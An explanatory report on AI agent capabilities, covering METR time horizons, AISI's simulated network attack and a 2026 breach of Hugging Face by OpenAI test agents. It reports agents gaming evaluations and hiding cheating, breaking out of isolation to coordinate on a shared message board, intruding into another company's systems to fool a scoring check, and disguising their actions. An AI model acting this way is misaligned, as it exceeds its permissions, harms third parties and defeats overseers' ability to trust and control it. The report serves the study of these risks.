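Tools can easily make up for some of a model's weak abilities, as saved reasoning did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Testing the model without tools can therefore make its weakest abilities look worse than they will be in use.

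Other models can fill more of the gaps in an agent's abilities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with complementary skills that together can do whatever a person can. Standard ways for agents to exchange messages and use tools make such a network easier to build, but high costs of using and connecting agents would slow its development.

How much a second model adds depends on whether it has the same valleys as the first. If each has three valleys and they share two, the pair together has only those two, and the share of five-ability plans that avoid every valley rises from 8% to 22%. If they shared none, it would rise to 100%. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so they may well have many valleys in common.

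People are the most versatile helpers. Toner expects teams of people and AI to remain important for a long time, because people can compensate for what AI does badly. She considers this a good sign for AI control, an approach that uses monitoring and restrictions to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they don't share human goals. A person who has to perform an essential step can refuse to do it or report what the agent is doing. In the ten-step example, if half of all potential helpers refused or reported the agent, the chance of success would fall from 90% to 45%.

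But not every helper will refuse. Someone who wants to do harm can supply the judgement an agent lacks and leave the technical work to the agent, and then its weaknesses offer no protection. Others may help without knowing what they are contributing to, and an AI that argues more persuasively than professional canvassers may be good at recruiting them.

Developers also have strong commercial reasons to fix an agent's weaknesses, since customers will pay more for one that needs no help. Morris and colleagues note that engineering work holds back much AI research, so a model that is especially good at programming could help researchers improve future models faster, even if it had few original ideas. They expect AI to stay uneven, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. Strength in AI research could therefore lead to improvements in all the weaker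 abilities, and an agent that still needed people for some step of a dangerous plan might have a successor that did not.

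## What AI agents have done in tests and incidents

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks. METR has skilled professionals do each task and records how long they take, then runs the agent on the same task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

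*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model can complete it half the time. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest update, published in November, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

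An agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the ratio Mineault and colleagues found, b is about 0.86. On that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 8-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR has too few short tasks to measure such high success rates. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of harm. An attacker who can try again may need only a 50% chance, while a company that lets an agent run its payroll needs much better than 99%.

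Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so GPT-5 was uneven even within a fairly narrow range of work.

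### Why the longest values are unreliable

To measure an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the agent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Before the November update, METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

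Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

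The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated more often than any other publicly tested model, and then tried to hide it. Finding flaws in a test takes skill, so the cheating is evidence of ability as well as bad behaviour.

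### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers to most of them, which is rarely true of office work. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends predicted the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

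Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about three and four. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so the numbers are rough. But OpenAI has reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

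Agents do worst when the task calls for judgement. In one test in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

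Another METR experiment compared the cost of research progress by people and by AI models. It used a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their 82 improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models then worked on the same problem with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

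METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. If the estimate includes the easy early gains, people would now also need more money for each further 1%. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but many weren't very original, though he praised one of GPT-5.5's. In other tests too, METR has found that agents are cheaper than people on small problems but fall behind as the budget grows.

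Agents can still do a lot of work when someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can check the result. Genewein and colleagues cite a project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks, and another in which AI found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Few human experts could do either as quickly.

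AI agents may already be speeding up AI research. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that its index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic had METR remove the most important evidence from its published report.

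### A simulated network attack

Computer attacks suit agents because an agent can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents' ability to attack a simulated company network. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

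If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean that Mythos got each step right about 96% of the time. This took one strong skill and the persistence to use it for a long time, but it didn't require Mythos to be better than people overall or to work with other agents.

However, the simulated network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the agents. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting someone who stopped the attack, the completion rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. The test shows that an agent can link many technical steps together, but not that it can do so undetected.

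### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible to solve in the intended way.

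OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

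The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the code and to fail them for using the wrong method, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version made no such check, and an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the code.

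This was very poor judgement. An agent with an impossible task would fail anyway, so it had little to lose by submitting the code. Some agents even deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be running part of the test, but the agents it sent to look found no sign of this.

The breach required the agents to be very good at breaking into computers and to keep trying for days, but not to be generally superior to humans. METR later used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and found the model's judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's.

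Large numbers helped because the agents shared what they found. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries in a row, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is less than 1 in 10,000. If they share each discovery, the chance that the group makes any one of them is

1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 97%,

and the chance of all three is about 91%. The real breach followed a similar pattern. One agent found a way in, another confirmed it and told the rest, and a third got much further. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

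The agents also organised themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which one agent handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. METR estimates that this successor gave out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. But the agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped them. The agents had not found a general way to deceive the scoring program by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. Many had stopped the day before, for reasons METR could not determine.

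These agents shared an aim and did not need a long-term plan for taking power. The breach is therefore good evidence for part of Karnofsky's argument, that numbers can make up for a lack of superior intelligence. It is weaker evidence that such agents could defeat people trying to stop them, since Hugging Face did shut them out. It also shows that keeping copies apart can be hard to rely on. After an earlier security problem, OpenAI moved to a fresh system on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left for one another. OpenAI let experiments restart the next day, and by 8 July agents were communicating again.

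AISI found cases similar to the breach in its own tests, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. At least 84% of the runs had none. METR cites AISI's report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. These cases all come from computer-security tests, which reward breaking into systems and may remove some of the usual safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would do the same.

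### How people investigated it

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Since they could not read all of this, they spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse it. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records.

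METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no person could have done the work in six days. People therefore had to rely on AI even though their own judgement was better. METR also couldn't rule out that its AI analysts had misled it, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

The investigation was more independent than most. METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond the computing credits, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. But OpenAI set the dates the investigators could consider, and the agreed questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its choices in writing the report.

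In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gives a personal opinion that the breach was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Later agents might hide their activity better, but the agents in this breach left an enormous record, and their attempts to alter it were mostly small experiments. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised.

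### Erratic or systematic failures

Whether agents fail at random or keep pursuing the same wrong goal matters a great deal for the risk. Random failures cause accidents and tend to ruin long plans. An agent that consistently pursues a wrong goal could do much more damage. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They asked models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

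error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 100. A small model's answers average 106 with a standard deviation of 6, so bias² and variance are both 36, and error-incoherence is 50%. A larger model's answers average 102 with a standard deviation of 4, so bias² is 4, variance is 16, and error-incoherence rises to 80%. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but a bigger share of its error is random.

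The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly more random.

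The effect of model size was less consistent. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance).

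Random errors are easier to fix, because averaging several answers removes much of the variance. In the example above, averaging 16 of the larger model's answers would cut its variance from 16 to 1 and its total error from 20 to 5. The remaining 4 comes from bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. Averaging also can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a company's files.

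Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A critical post on LessWrong argued that the paper overstates its case. One good reason to agree with the post is that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random, and this share can rise even as the model becomes less erratic, as it did for the larger model in the example. Even if only a small share of an agent's errors is systematic, those errors could do the most damage.

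A second problem is that most of the study's tasks had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing. They expect that if developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a better model gets closer to whatever its training rewards.

The Hugging Face breach looks more like that second case. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task. Hundreds of agents worked for days to deceive a scoring program, which is systematic behaviour even if the details were muddled. The agents influenced one another, so they don't count as hundreds of separate cases. But many had begun looking for ways to cheat before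 they found the board, and GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in METR's separate tests, which suggests the habit did not come only from the group.
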